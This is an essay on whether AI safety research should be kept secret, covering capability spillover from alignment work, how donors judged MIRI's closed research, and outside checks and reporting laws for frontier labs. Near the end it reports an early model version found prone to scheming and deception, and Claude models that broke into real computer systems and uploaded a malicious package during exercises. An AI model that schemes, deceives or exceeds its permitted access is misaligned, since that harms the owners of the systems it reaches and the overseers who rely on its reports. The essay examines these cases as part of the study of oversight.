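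They also disagreed about whether the method would have been adopted anyway. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used it or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman also cared about safety and had worked alongside Christiano, so his interest was not independent. Anthropic was the only other major lab the critic knew of that had set up RLHF before ChatGPT, and many of the same people worked there.

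Another reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something earlier matters. That applies to harm as well as benefit, since developing RLHF two years early would bring forward both the alignment research that builds on it and the products that use it.

RLHF shows that alignment research can advance capabilities, but it is weaker evidence that publishing the research does. OpenAI did much of the research on RLHF and also built ChatGPT, so it could still have released ChatGPT if Christiano's team had published nothing, although its rivals might have taken longer to catch up. A nondisclosure policy does not stop alignment research from advancing capabilities within the organisation that adopts it, unless the organisation also agrees not to use the results.

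### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks. In 2022, Anthropic published interpretability research on induction heads, components of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. That December, the designers of a new architecture called H3 cited this research as an inspiration.

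Most language models use attention, which compares each piece of text with the others. For a text of $n$ pieces, this takes roughly $n^2$ operations. H3 replaces most of the attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text and needs roughly $n \log n$ operations. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work for attention but only slightly more than doubles it for the state space model. The later Hyena architecture built on H3, and its paper also cited the research on induction heads.

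Anthropic's work on induction heads probably helped the designers of H3, a state space architecture, see what their model lacked. The designers of Mamba, another state space architecture, built on H3 in 2023, and companies including AI21 and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba with attention. One researcher discussing H3 earlier in 2023 knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to the best models, but that assessment is now dated. Researchers had been developing state space models before Anthropic described induction heads, though, and nobody has measured how much time the interpretability work saved H3's designers.

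Concern about H3 helped start a debate in early 2023 over whether to publish interpretability research at all. Two alignment researchers gathered opinions and concluded there was no general answer. They recommended showing the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They warned that a few findings would probably do most of the good and most of the harm. A group that has published five minor results without trouble has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

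Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large field that included academics, and thought that trying to predict every indirect effect would paralyse it. He would still ask whether a result directly helped capabilities researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models. Soares also wanted a thriving community, but one that shared its findings only among its members. Stephen Casper, another researcher, thought that if work was too risky to publish, it was often better not to do it. He also noted that many methods for making networks easier to interpret make them perform worse.

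Some participants expected the danger to grow as the field improved. One thought that people would need to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this knowledge would probably also allow huge gains in capabilities. If so, the small spillover from early interpretability research is weak evidence of how much a successful field would produce.

Pessimists also argued that capabilities research is easier and employs more people, so capabilities researchers would make more use of any general insight. Others replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable. I find the reply convincing for ordinary results but not for a rare insight that makes a new kind of system possible.

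 Such an insight might help capabilities researchers more than a hundred ordinary papers.

Some researchers now treat spillover as a goal. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a later essay on Stanford University's website, sustained study of attention has already led to many fundamental improvements in models. The essay recommends looking for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. If the field follows this advice and succeeds, it will produce more capability spillover, whatever its members think about safety.

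### How many days secrecy can save

A calculation with invented numbers shows how rediscovery limits the benefit of secrecy. Suppose that publishing an alignment result has a 5% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by 60 days, and otherwise has no effect on when it arrives. The expected cost of publishing is

$$0.05 \times 60 = 3 \text{ days}$$

If rivals would find the result themselves 30 days later, secrecy can delay them by at most 30 days. The most it can save is then $0.05 \times 30 = 1.5$ days. More generally, if the chance of harm is $p$, the possible acceleration is $d$ days and rediscovery takes $r$ days, secrecy saves at most

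$$p \times \min(d, r)$$

| Time until rivals rediscover the result | Most that secrecy can save |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.35 days |
| 30 days | 1.5 days |
| 60 days or more | 3 days |

Publishing also speeds up alignment work. Suppose publishing a result has a 40% chance of saving 20 days for the other alignment researchers who use it, an expected gain of 8 days. If they are doing a tenth of the remaining alignment work and nobody else has to wait for them, the whole effort gains roughly 0.8 days, which is less than the 1.5 days that secrecy could save. If they are doing a quarter of the work, the gain is 2 days and publishing is better. If all the other work has to wait for theirs, the whole effort gains the full 8 days.

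Soares thought that alignment research was largely serial, which means that withholding a result slows down anyone who needs it for their next step. He also thought that few outsiders could use MIRI's results, in which case withholding them does little harm. The case for withholding a result therefore depends heavily on whether anyone outside MIRI is waiting for it.

It also treats a day of delay as equal in value to a day of alignment progress. Christiano gave reasons to value early delays less. He expected most effective safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous, because researchers could then study the problems directly. He also thought that holding back useful methods could lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and then to advance it more abruptly once they recognized its potential.

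Secrecy is most useful for results that are both powerful and far from what anyone else is working on. An idea with a 0.1% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by 3,000 days brings it forward by 3 days in expectation. If rivals would find the idea within 30 days, secrecy saves at most 0.03 expected days. But they would probably take longer to find such an unusual idea, and if they took two years, secrecy could save 0.73 expected days.

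### The same theorem at two labs

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three simple statements to be true, and asks whether all the conditions can hold together. With $n$ true-or-false variables, there are $2^n$ combinations to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c$ greater than zero, but the labs' algorithms need fewer.

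OpenAI announced its result on 26 October. Anthropic released its own paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and Anthropic described OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. If Anthropic had tried to keep the idea secret, it would have stayed secret for ten days. In the example above, a ten-day delay saves at most half a day.

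The hypothesis had stood for 27 years when two labs refuted it in the same month, soon after both had built models capable of doing so. Once one lab's model can find a result, a rival's comparable model may soon find it too, so the time to rediscovery can fall suddenly from decades to days. In 2018, MIRI could reasonably have expected a mathematical idea to stay private for years, but a lab can't safely assume this now.

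Within days, two other experts, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). They had seen the announcement, so their proofs were not rediscoveries, but they do suggest that publishing even a difficult result can help skilled readers almost immediately.

One coincidence isn't enough to estimate how often labs duplicate each other's results. Earlier that month OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it tried, so it must have tried more than 3,720. Suppose a second lab tried the same problems and solved a random 10% of them. It would duplicate about 37 of OpenAI's 372 results, which would look like a lot of rediscovery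 even though it had missed the other 335. The real overlap would probably be larger, since both labs' models would tend to solve the easier problems.

The theorem was also unusually well suited to rediscovery. Everyone in the field knew the question, and both labs could check their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Some alignment problems are similar. The tiling agents problem has a precise mathematical form, so a current model might well rediscover Soares's unpublished solution if it is correct. But in much of its deconfusion work, MIRI was trying to find the right question, and no program can check whether someone has found it.

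Research on cheaper training is closer to the 3-SAT case, because a lab can measure whether a change gives better results for the same computing power. Rivals may therefore rediscover capabilities ideas faster than alignment researchers rediscover alignment ideas. If so, withholding a result that contains both kinds of idea would delay alignment work longer than it delayed dangerous AI.

Outsiders will have trouble testing this, because labs seldom announce their most valuable training methods. They gave up little by publishing the 3-SAT result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. If two labs found the same way to halve the cost of training, both would probably keep it secret.

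### The value of a useful idea

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, who thought that more efficient use of computing power, rather than more of it, appeared to be a very large component of the acceleration in AI research. To the extent that progress comes from better methods, a developer can gain a lot by reading about them, even if it can't buy larger computers.

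Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the lead that any particular idea gives. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every six months, an idea that cuts the requirement by 10% is worth about 28 days of progress. If the halving takes two years, the same idea is worth about 111 days. Rapid efficiency gains make ideas more important as a whole, but they don't show that a typical leaked idea would save a rival much time.

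Anthropic has applied this concern to evidence about safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside researchers might have helped to choose between them, so the redactions harmed the alignment record.

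In November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's perplexity figures. Mowshowitz quotes him as acknowledging that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that labs rarely share this kind of data, and published Anthropic's figures in return. Such figures show how well a lab's methods work without explaining them, so they probably help rivals much less than a training recipe would.

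### Was MIRI's mathematics likely to spill over?

MIRI's published mathematics probably never posed a large risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Soares could not tell whether its theory would turn out more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, but either way developers would have needed years of engineering to apply it. MIRI's early 2020 newsletter illustrates how far this work was from application. MIRI's researchers were commenting on how decision theories handle an agent whose choices others can predict, and on how to represent agents in diagrams of cause and effect without assuming agency from the start.

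Machine learning advanced through larger networks, more data, human feedback and more efficient training, with no obvious contribution from MIRI's mathematics. This shows that developers did not need what MIRI was holding back, although it could still have helped them.

The closed programme that MIRI began in 2017 was riskier because it aimed to replace gradient descent. A working replacement might have been directly useful to anyone building AI, and few others were looking for one, so they could have taken years to rediscover it. If MIRI had given the programme a 5% chance of success and expected a published success to bring dangerous AI forward by a year, the expected speedup from publishing would have been about 18 days. Almost all of that speedup would have come from publishing a success, so MIRI could have avoided most of it by working openly until the research began to show impressive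 results and then closing it, as Kwa later suggested for his own project.

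## How outsiders judged work they could not read

Anyone who considered donating to MIRI after November 2018 had to judge its research without reading most of it. The most detailed public record of such an attempt comes from Larks, a pseudonymous forum writer with a background in investment. Every December he read what AI safety organisations had published, compared it with what they had spent, and explained where he would donate. He likened the job to a securities analyst's. His review also reached non-specialists through *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex that recommended it to people who wanted to support AI safety.

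Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI under its earlier name, had friends on the staff, and had donated for many years because he thought its work was hard to replace. But he put more weight on results than on impressions of people. He worried that donors who back whoever seems brilliant end up funding persuasive talkers and their own friends. He made an exception for new organisations, which have no results yet and need money from people who know them well until they have a track record that strangers can judge. MIRI was 18 years old in 2018, but its new policy left strangers with about as much information as they would have about a start-up.

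### Innocent and guilty reasons for silence

Larks wrote that MIRI published "essentially nothing" in 2018 apart from a few posts and some papers with researchers elsewhere, which he found very awkward. A year earlier, he had understood that MIRI would do secret research in addition to its existing programmes, but now nearly everything was closed.

He saw a risk whether or not donors funded people who say "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret". Charlatans can say the same, but a researcher who is refused money may publish a dangerous finding to keep their funding. He also wondered whether it was wise to publicise that another group was doing secret research, which is a version of Bostrom's attention hazard.

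Larks took seriously the innocent explanation that the field might contain enough hazardous ideas to make secrecy necessary, and that researchers who couldn't keep secrets might sensibly avoid risky topics. If somebody had to do this work in secret, he wasn't sure anyone was much better suited to it than MIRI.

He also listed three guilty explanations. The team might have produced nothing worth publishing, it might enjoy believing it had exciting secrets, or it might be doing something bad and hoping not to get caught. In 2019 he added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested they at least believed in their work. But he thought many talented, reclusive teams in history had spent years on something pointless.

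Self-deception is the hardest of these for a donor to rule out, because the people involved would sincerely deny it. Even a team honest enough to admit that its main programme had produced nothing, as MIRI later did, can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

### Three ways to trust a closed group

Larks considered three remedies. One was to fund secret research only by people of impeccable character, whose moral code the donor understood and trusted. He didn't think MIRI's staff met this standard, and said the same of many other organisations. Even if they had met it, their good character would have protected donors from fraud but not from having their money wasted in good faith.

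Another remedy was for major donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks joked that if MIRI was doing this, it was keeping the arrangement secret from him, which perhaps showed how well it kept secrets. This remedy needs a reader who understands the research, has no stake in it, and is willing to say publicly if it is bad. A donor who has already given millions may not want to say that.

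Larks wondered whether employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing while still protecting dangerous ideas. Such leaks might expose fraud, but employees have little reason to leak when their team is merely stuck, since that isn't wrongdoing. Agreements at some frontier labs also discouraged staff from criticising their employer after they left.

Larks mentioned a fourth approach in 2018, when he planned to give money to individual researchers who had already done useful work. He did not connect it with secrecy, but a donor could pay a closed group the same way, after it released something good. The donor would then never pay for secret work that turned out to be worthless. However, the group would need other funding in the meantime and would never be paid for a result too dangerous to release.

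### Four years of decisions

Larks wrote his conclusions in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. The table gives his decisions and his rough estimates of how long MIRI could have run on its reserves.

| Review | MIRI's reserves | His reason for giving elsewhere | Where he planned to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.5 years | He could not donate "in good faith" without more disclosure; MIRI also had a large budget and reserves | CHAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, individual researchers |
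| 2019 | 1.4 years | The same lack of disclosure, and a large budget | CHAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Ought, the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2020 | 2.1 years | Good people and a good track record, but no tangible evidence for many years | CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund, probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| 2021 | 5.2 years | Many of the best groups were companies, had enough money, or disclosed too little for him to evaluate | The Long-Term Future Fund |

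MIRI had enough money without him. Its reserves reached about $30 million in 2021, helped by some large cryptocurrency donations, and it didn't hold a fundraiser that year. Soares had expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, and MIRI did lose at least this donor because of it, but a few rich supporters more than made up for any such losses, which left MIRI with less need to satisfy outsiders.

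Larks published his 2020 review just before MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that senior staff had become more pessimistic about the closed research. He added a note to the review on Christmas Day. A reader who had donated because of the original review would have known less about the programme's prospects than MIRI's staff did. A year later, Larks wrote that the news had not significantly changed his opinion of MIRI, because he had never given it much credit for research he couldn't see.

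He was willing to accept confidentiality if he could see enough himself. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports small projects and individual researchers, had disclosed little publicly, but he thought what it had told him privately was adequate. This was close to his idea of a donor with inside access, except that his readers now had to trust him. He also told them that year that he had many conflicts of interest and that another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing all of them individually.

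In 2021 Larks also asked each organisation which other group it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily. People inside the field may know things about each other's unpublished work that a reviewer doesn't, so such a poll could help donors judge closed groups. However, he warned that the poll probably favoured well-known and socially central organisations, and some of those he asked may have hoped for grants from the fund.

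### How much silence should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a closed policy makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a research team is productive. The team has an open policy, under which a productive team has a 20% chance of publishing nothing in a year and an unproductive team has a 90% chance. If the team publishes nothing, the donor should lower the estimate to

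$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.09$$

Now suppose the team has a closed policy, under which a productive team has a 90% chance of publishing nothing and an unproductive team is certain to publish nothing. After a silent year, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 0.28$$

The donor has learned almost nothing. If each year is independent, the estimate is still about 24% even after three silent years, compared with less than 1% under the open policy.

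If a dollar does five times as much good with a productive team as it does elsewhere, and no good with an unproductive team, then a team with a 28% chance of being productive is worth funding, but one with a 9% chance is not. A team with nothing to show would therefore gain a lot by closing its research, which is the abuse that worried Larks.

Donors can guard against this by treating the choice of policy as evidence too. If unproductive teams are twice as likely as productive ones to close their research, the estimate falls to about 18% when the team adopts the policy, and to about 16% after the first silent year. At 16%, the team is no longer worth funding. But a donor who makes this adjustment also penalises teams that closed their research because it was dangerous.

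In the example, a closed team that publishes something must be productive. Real teams are harder to classify, and MIRI did keep publishing some mathematics. But a donor can learn much more from an occasional strong result by a closed group than from several years of silence. A group that wants both secrecy and donations has a good reason to publish the impressive result that is safest to disclose.

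### Replies from Pace and Kosoy

In a long reply to the 2019 review, Ben Pace wrote that he had supported donating to MIRI for several years without understanding most of its technical research. He had read MIRI's reasoning for choosing its research problems and found it coherent, and he was impressed that this reasoning had led MIRI to see early on that AI might be an existential risk. The papers rarely changed his mind, and only *Embedded Agency* gave him a sense of what the research was about.

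Pace therefore thought that he had lost little when MIRI closed its research. He also doubted that anyone had checked the work much more when it was open. Most academics and companies had no interest in it. Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong did engage with it, and Pace was sorry that they couldn't read the new work. But Christiano and Dai had mostly said that they didn't see why the approach would succeed, and Pace doubted that either would have proved that it failed.

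Pace found it implausible that MIRI had adopted a closed policy to hide a lack of results, because it had also been cautious when it certainly had a result to withhold. It had hesitated for months over publishing logical induction. He therefore didn't think the policy was a sign that MIRI was unproductive. He also trusted Soares, who said he had solved the original tiling agents problem.

This is a reasonable argument about MIRI's honesty but a weaker one about its progress, because a group can reason well about which problems matter and still fail to solve them. Pace expected MIRI to be "largely chugging along", with more direction and focus than a few years earlier. A year later, MIRI's leaders gave up on the main programme.

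Pace valued frank reports like Soares's downbeat 2019 update because he had so little else to go on. Larks gave that update little weight because he thought an organisation's account of its own progress mostly depends on how optimistic it is or how keen to sell itself. Pace answered that an unflattering report was unlikely to be a sales pitch. Without such reports, he wrote, he might support MIRI for about five years and then learn that its staff had increasingly come to see the research as doomed. MIRI's admission in December 2020 spared donors a wait that long. Pace also wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results, including the tiling one, and thought the secrecy was "pretty bad" for public discussion.

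Pace teased Larks for complaining both that MIRI might have no good research and that it was hiding its best research. But both complaints can be fair, since donors were wasting money if the closed work was bad, and other researchers were missing it if it was good.

Vanessa Kosoy, who disclosed that MIRI funded her research, thought it was fair to judge an alignment organisation only by its public output, but wrong to disqualify one for also having closed work. She compared secret research to management overhead. Donors would rather not pay for either, but an organisation with high overhead may still achieve more per dollar than one with low overhead. She made most of her own work public and didn't pursue research she thought would increase risk.

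Kosoy's rule values closed work at zero, which gives donors a cautious minimum and leaves charlatans with nothing to gain. It would probably have led Larks to the same decision in 2019. In that year's review, he called one paper by MIRI's researchers and two by CHAI's excellent. MIRI had spent $6 million and CHAI $2 million, so MIRI spent $6 million per excellent paper and CHAI $1 million. These counts are tiny and reflect one reader's taste, but they show that a group that keeps most of its work closed needs exceptionally good public work to compete under the rule.

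Public work can also show how a group thinks. Larks reviewed two critiques of MIRI's decision theory by academic philosophers. He thought the philosophers' main objections were mistaken, but they convinced him that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were criticising. He suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academia. By then a leading philosophy journal had accepted another of MIRI's papers on decision theory, and Pace counted the acceptance in MIRI's favour. Both the critiques and the acceptance depended on MIRI making its decision theory public.

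### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, which advises the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on their giving, came closest to the expert donor Larks had in mind. In 2016 it asked academics and its own technical advisers to assess MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its verdict and partly because MIRI had done a lot to draw attention to the problem.

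In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical grant-making on AI, put the chance that MIRI's work on reliable agents would prove very helpful at about 10%. Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy's advisers respected. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now saw a stronger case that it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It was also giving more to AI safety in general, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

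A published paper and one favourable expert review helped raise support for MIRI from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, which counts against Pace's view that openness brought little extra checking. When another commenter brought up the grant, Pace agreed and said it was one reason he wanted MIRI to write up some results.

Open Philanthropy gave more during the closed years. In 2019 it awarded about $2.65 million over two years, and in 2020 about $7.7 million over two years. It left the amounts to a committee it had created to decide on grants to organisations connected with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy published no technical assessment like the one from 2016, and did not say whether committee members had read the closed research.

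| Grant | Amount per year | Public technical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | A critical review of MIRI's papers |
| 2017 | $1.25 million | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | About $1.3 million | No new review |
| 2020 | About $3.9 million | No new review |

Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI came in the year that MIRI's leaders gave up on their main programme. The timing doesn't prove that the grant was a mistake, since a funder that backs work with a 10% chance of success should expect most of it to fail. The grant also supported the whole institute, including its public research. But a small donor who wanted to follow Open Philanthropy's lead had only a short public explanation to go on, and would have been trusting the funder's undisclosed reasoning about research that MIRI hadn't disclosed either.

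Like Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded MIRI. Between December 2018 and November 2019, it gave away about $1.6 million, mostly to large organisations, and its largest grant was $600,000 to MIRI. Larger funders were evidently more willing than Larks to support closed research. They may have had better information or relied more on knowing the people.

### A request for the accounts

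During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a donor suggested that it publish the hours spent on its most dangerous projects and, for the rest of its past work, a record of what each project had produced and cost. A MIRI employee replied but supplied neither.

The request was modest. Suppose MIRI had listed three nondisclosed projects without naming their subjects: a 30,000-hour project that it considered a failure, an ongoing project that had taken 4,000 hours so far, and a 1,000-hour project whose result it had shared with two other groups. A donor still couldn't have judged the successful project, but would have learned that most of the time had gone into a failure. The donor could also have asked the two groups whether the result was useful and roughly checked the hours against the payroll.

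A list like this would reveal very little to anyone trying to build AI, but it could embarrass MIRI. A closed group could avoid having to reconstruct the hours years later by keeping the list from the start.

### What outsiders can check at the frontier labs

Frontier labs don't depend on small donors. Larks thought OpenAI and DeepMind did good safety research but saw no way for ordinary donors to affect it, so he had no donation to withhold if they published less. Regulators, customers and other researchers have to judge the labs instead, and they have some evidence that was never available to MIRI's donors.

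Once a model is on sale, outsiders can repeat some of the tests described in its system card and compare the results. They can't repeat tests on earlier versions, or find out which tests the lab ran but left out of the card. Some cards do contain unflattering results. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had found an early version so prone to scheming and deception that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version, which outsiders could test, but they had to rely on Apollo and Anthropic for information about the early one.

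Outside testers of frontier labs are in a similar position to Larks's donor with inside access. They can look at unreleased models and internal documents, then tell everyone else what they concluded. Because of Anthropic's redactions, a reader of METR's assessment can confirm that an independent group reached the conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them. Testers who depend on a lab's invitation also have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

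Incident disclosures describe failures that occurred outside tests or when a test went beyond its intended limits. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its September report, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

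Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's account of the four incidents it disclosed. The owners of the affected systems have their own logs, and the repository should have a record of the upload. Anthropic's judgement about concealment is harder to check because it depends on the models' reasoning and on transcripts that Anthropic holds. Outsiders also cannot tell from the four incidents how many others went unnoticed or unreported. British government testers reported a separate incident, so Anthropic was not the only source of such reports.

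### Legal duties to report

Under voluntary disclosure, as under a closed research policy, silence doesn't show that nothing happened. Suppose a lab has a 40% chance of a serious incident in a given quarter and would disclose half of such incidents. If it discloses nothing, the chance that it had one is still 25%. If a law raised the share of incidents it reported to 95%, that chance would fall to about 3%. A reporting duty can therefore be useful even in a quarter with no reports.

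California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and the main results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, which matters more now that labs may keep their strongest systems to themselves. The law forbids false or misleading statements about these risks, so a lab could be fined for publishing a claim it knows to be wrong.

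However, the public won't see most of what the labs report. The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only an annual overview without names. In the example, officials could lower their estimate to 3% after a quiet quarter, while everyone else's would stay at 25%.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. The definition mainly covers actual death or injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers to escape control. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed probably fell outside it, since Anthropic reported no injuries and no deception. A lab that did only what the law requires might never have disclosed them.

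SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If California counts operations as Anthropic does, the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not have applied to most of Anthropic's releases that year. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but outsiders would then be relying on its goodwill rather than the law.

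The European Union's AI Act covers more models because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the office a detailed report on each model. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the training data and sometimes shortened versions of the safety documents.

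Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, examine models directly or through independent experts it appoints, and fine developers that refuse. No donor to MIRI could insist on seeing its closed research, and METR sees only what a lab agrees to show it. The Commission can demand test results that a lab left out of its system card, but it must either suspect that they exist or ask for everything.
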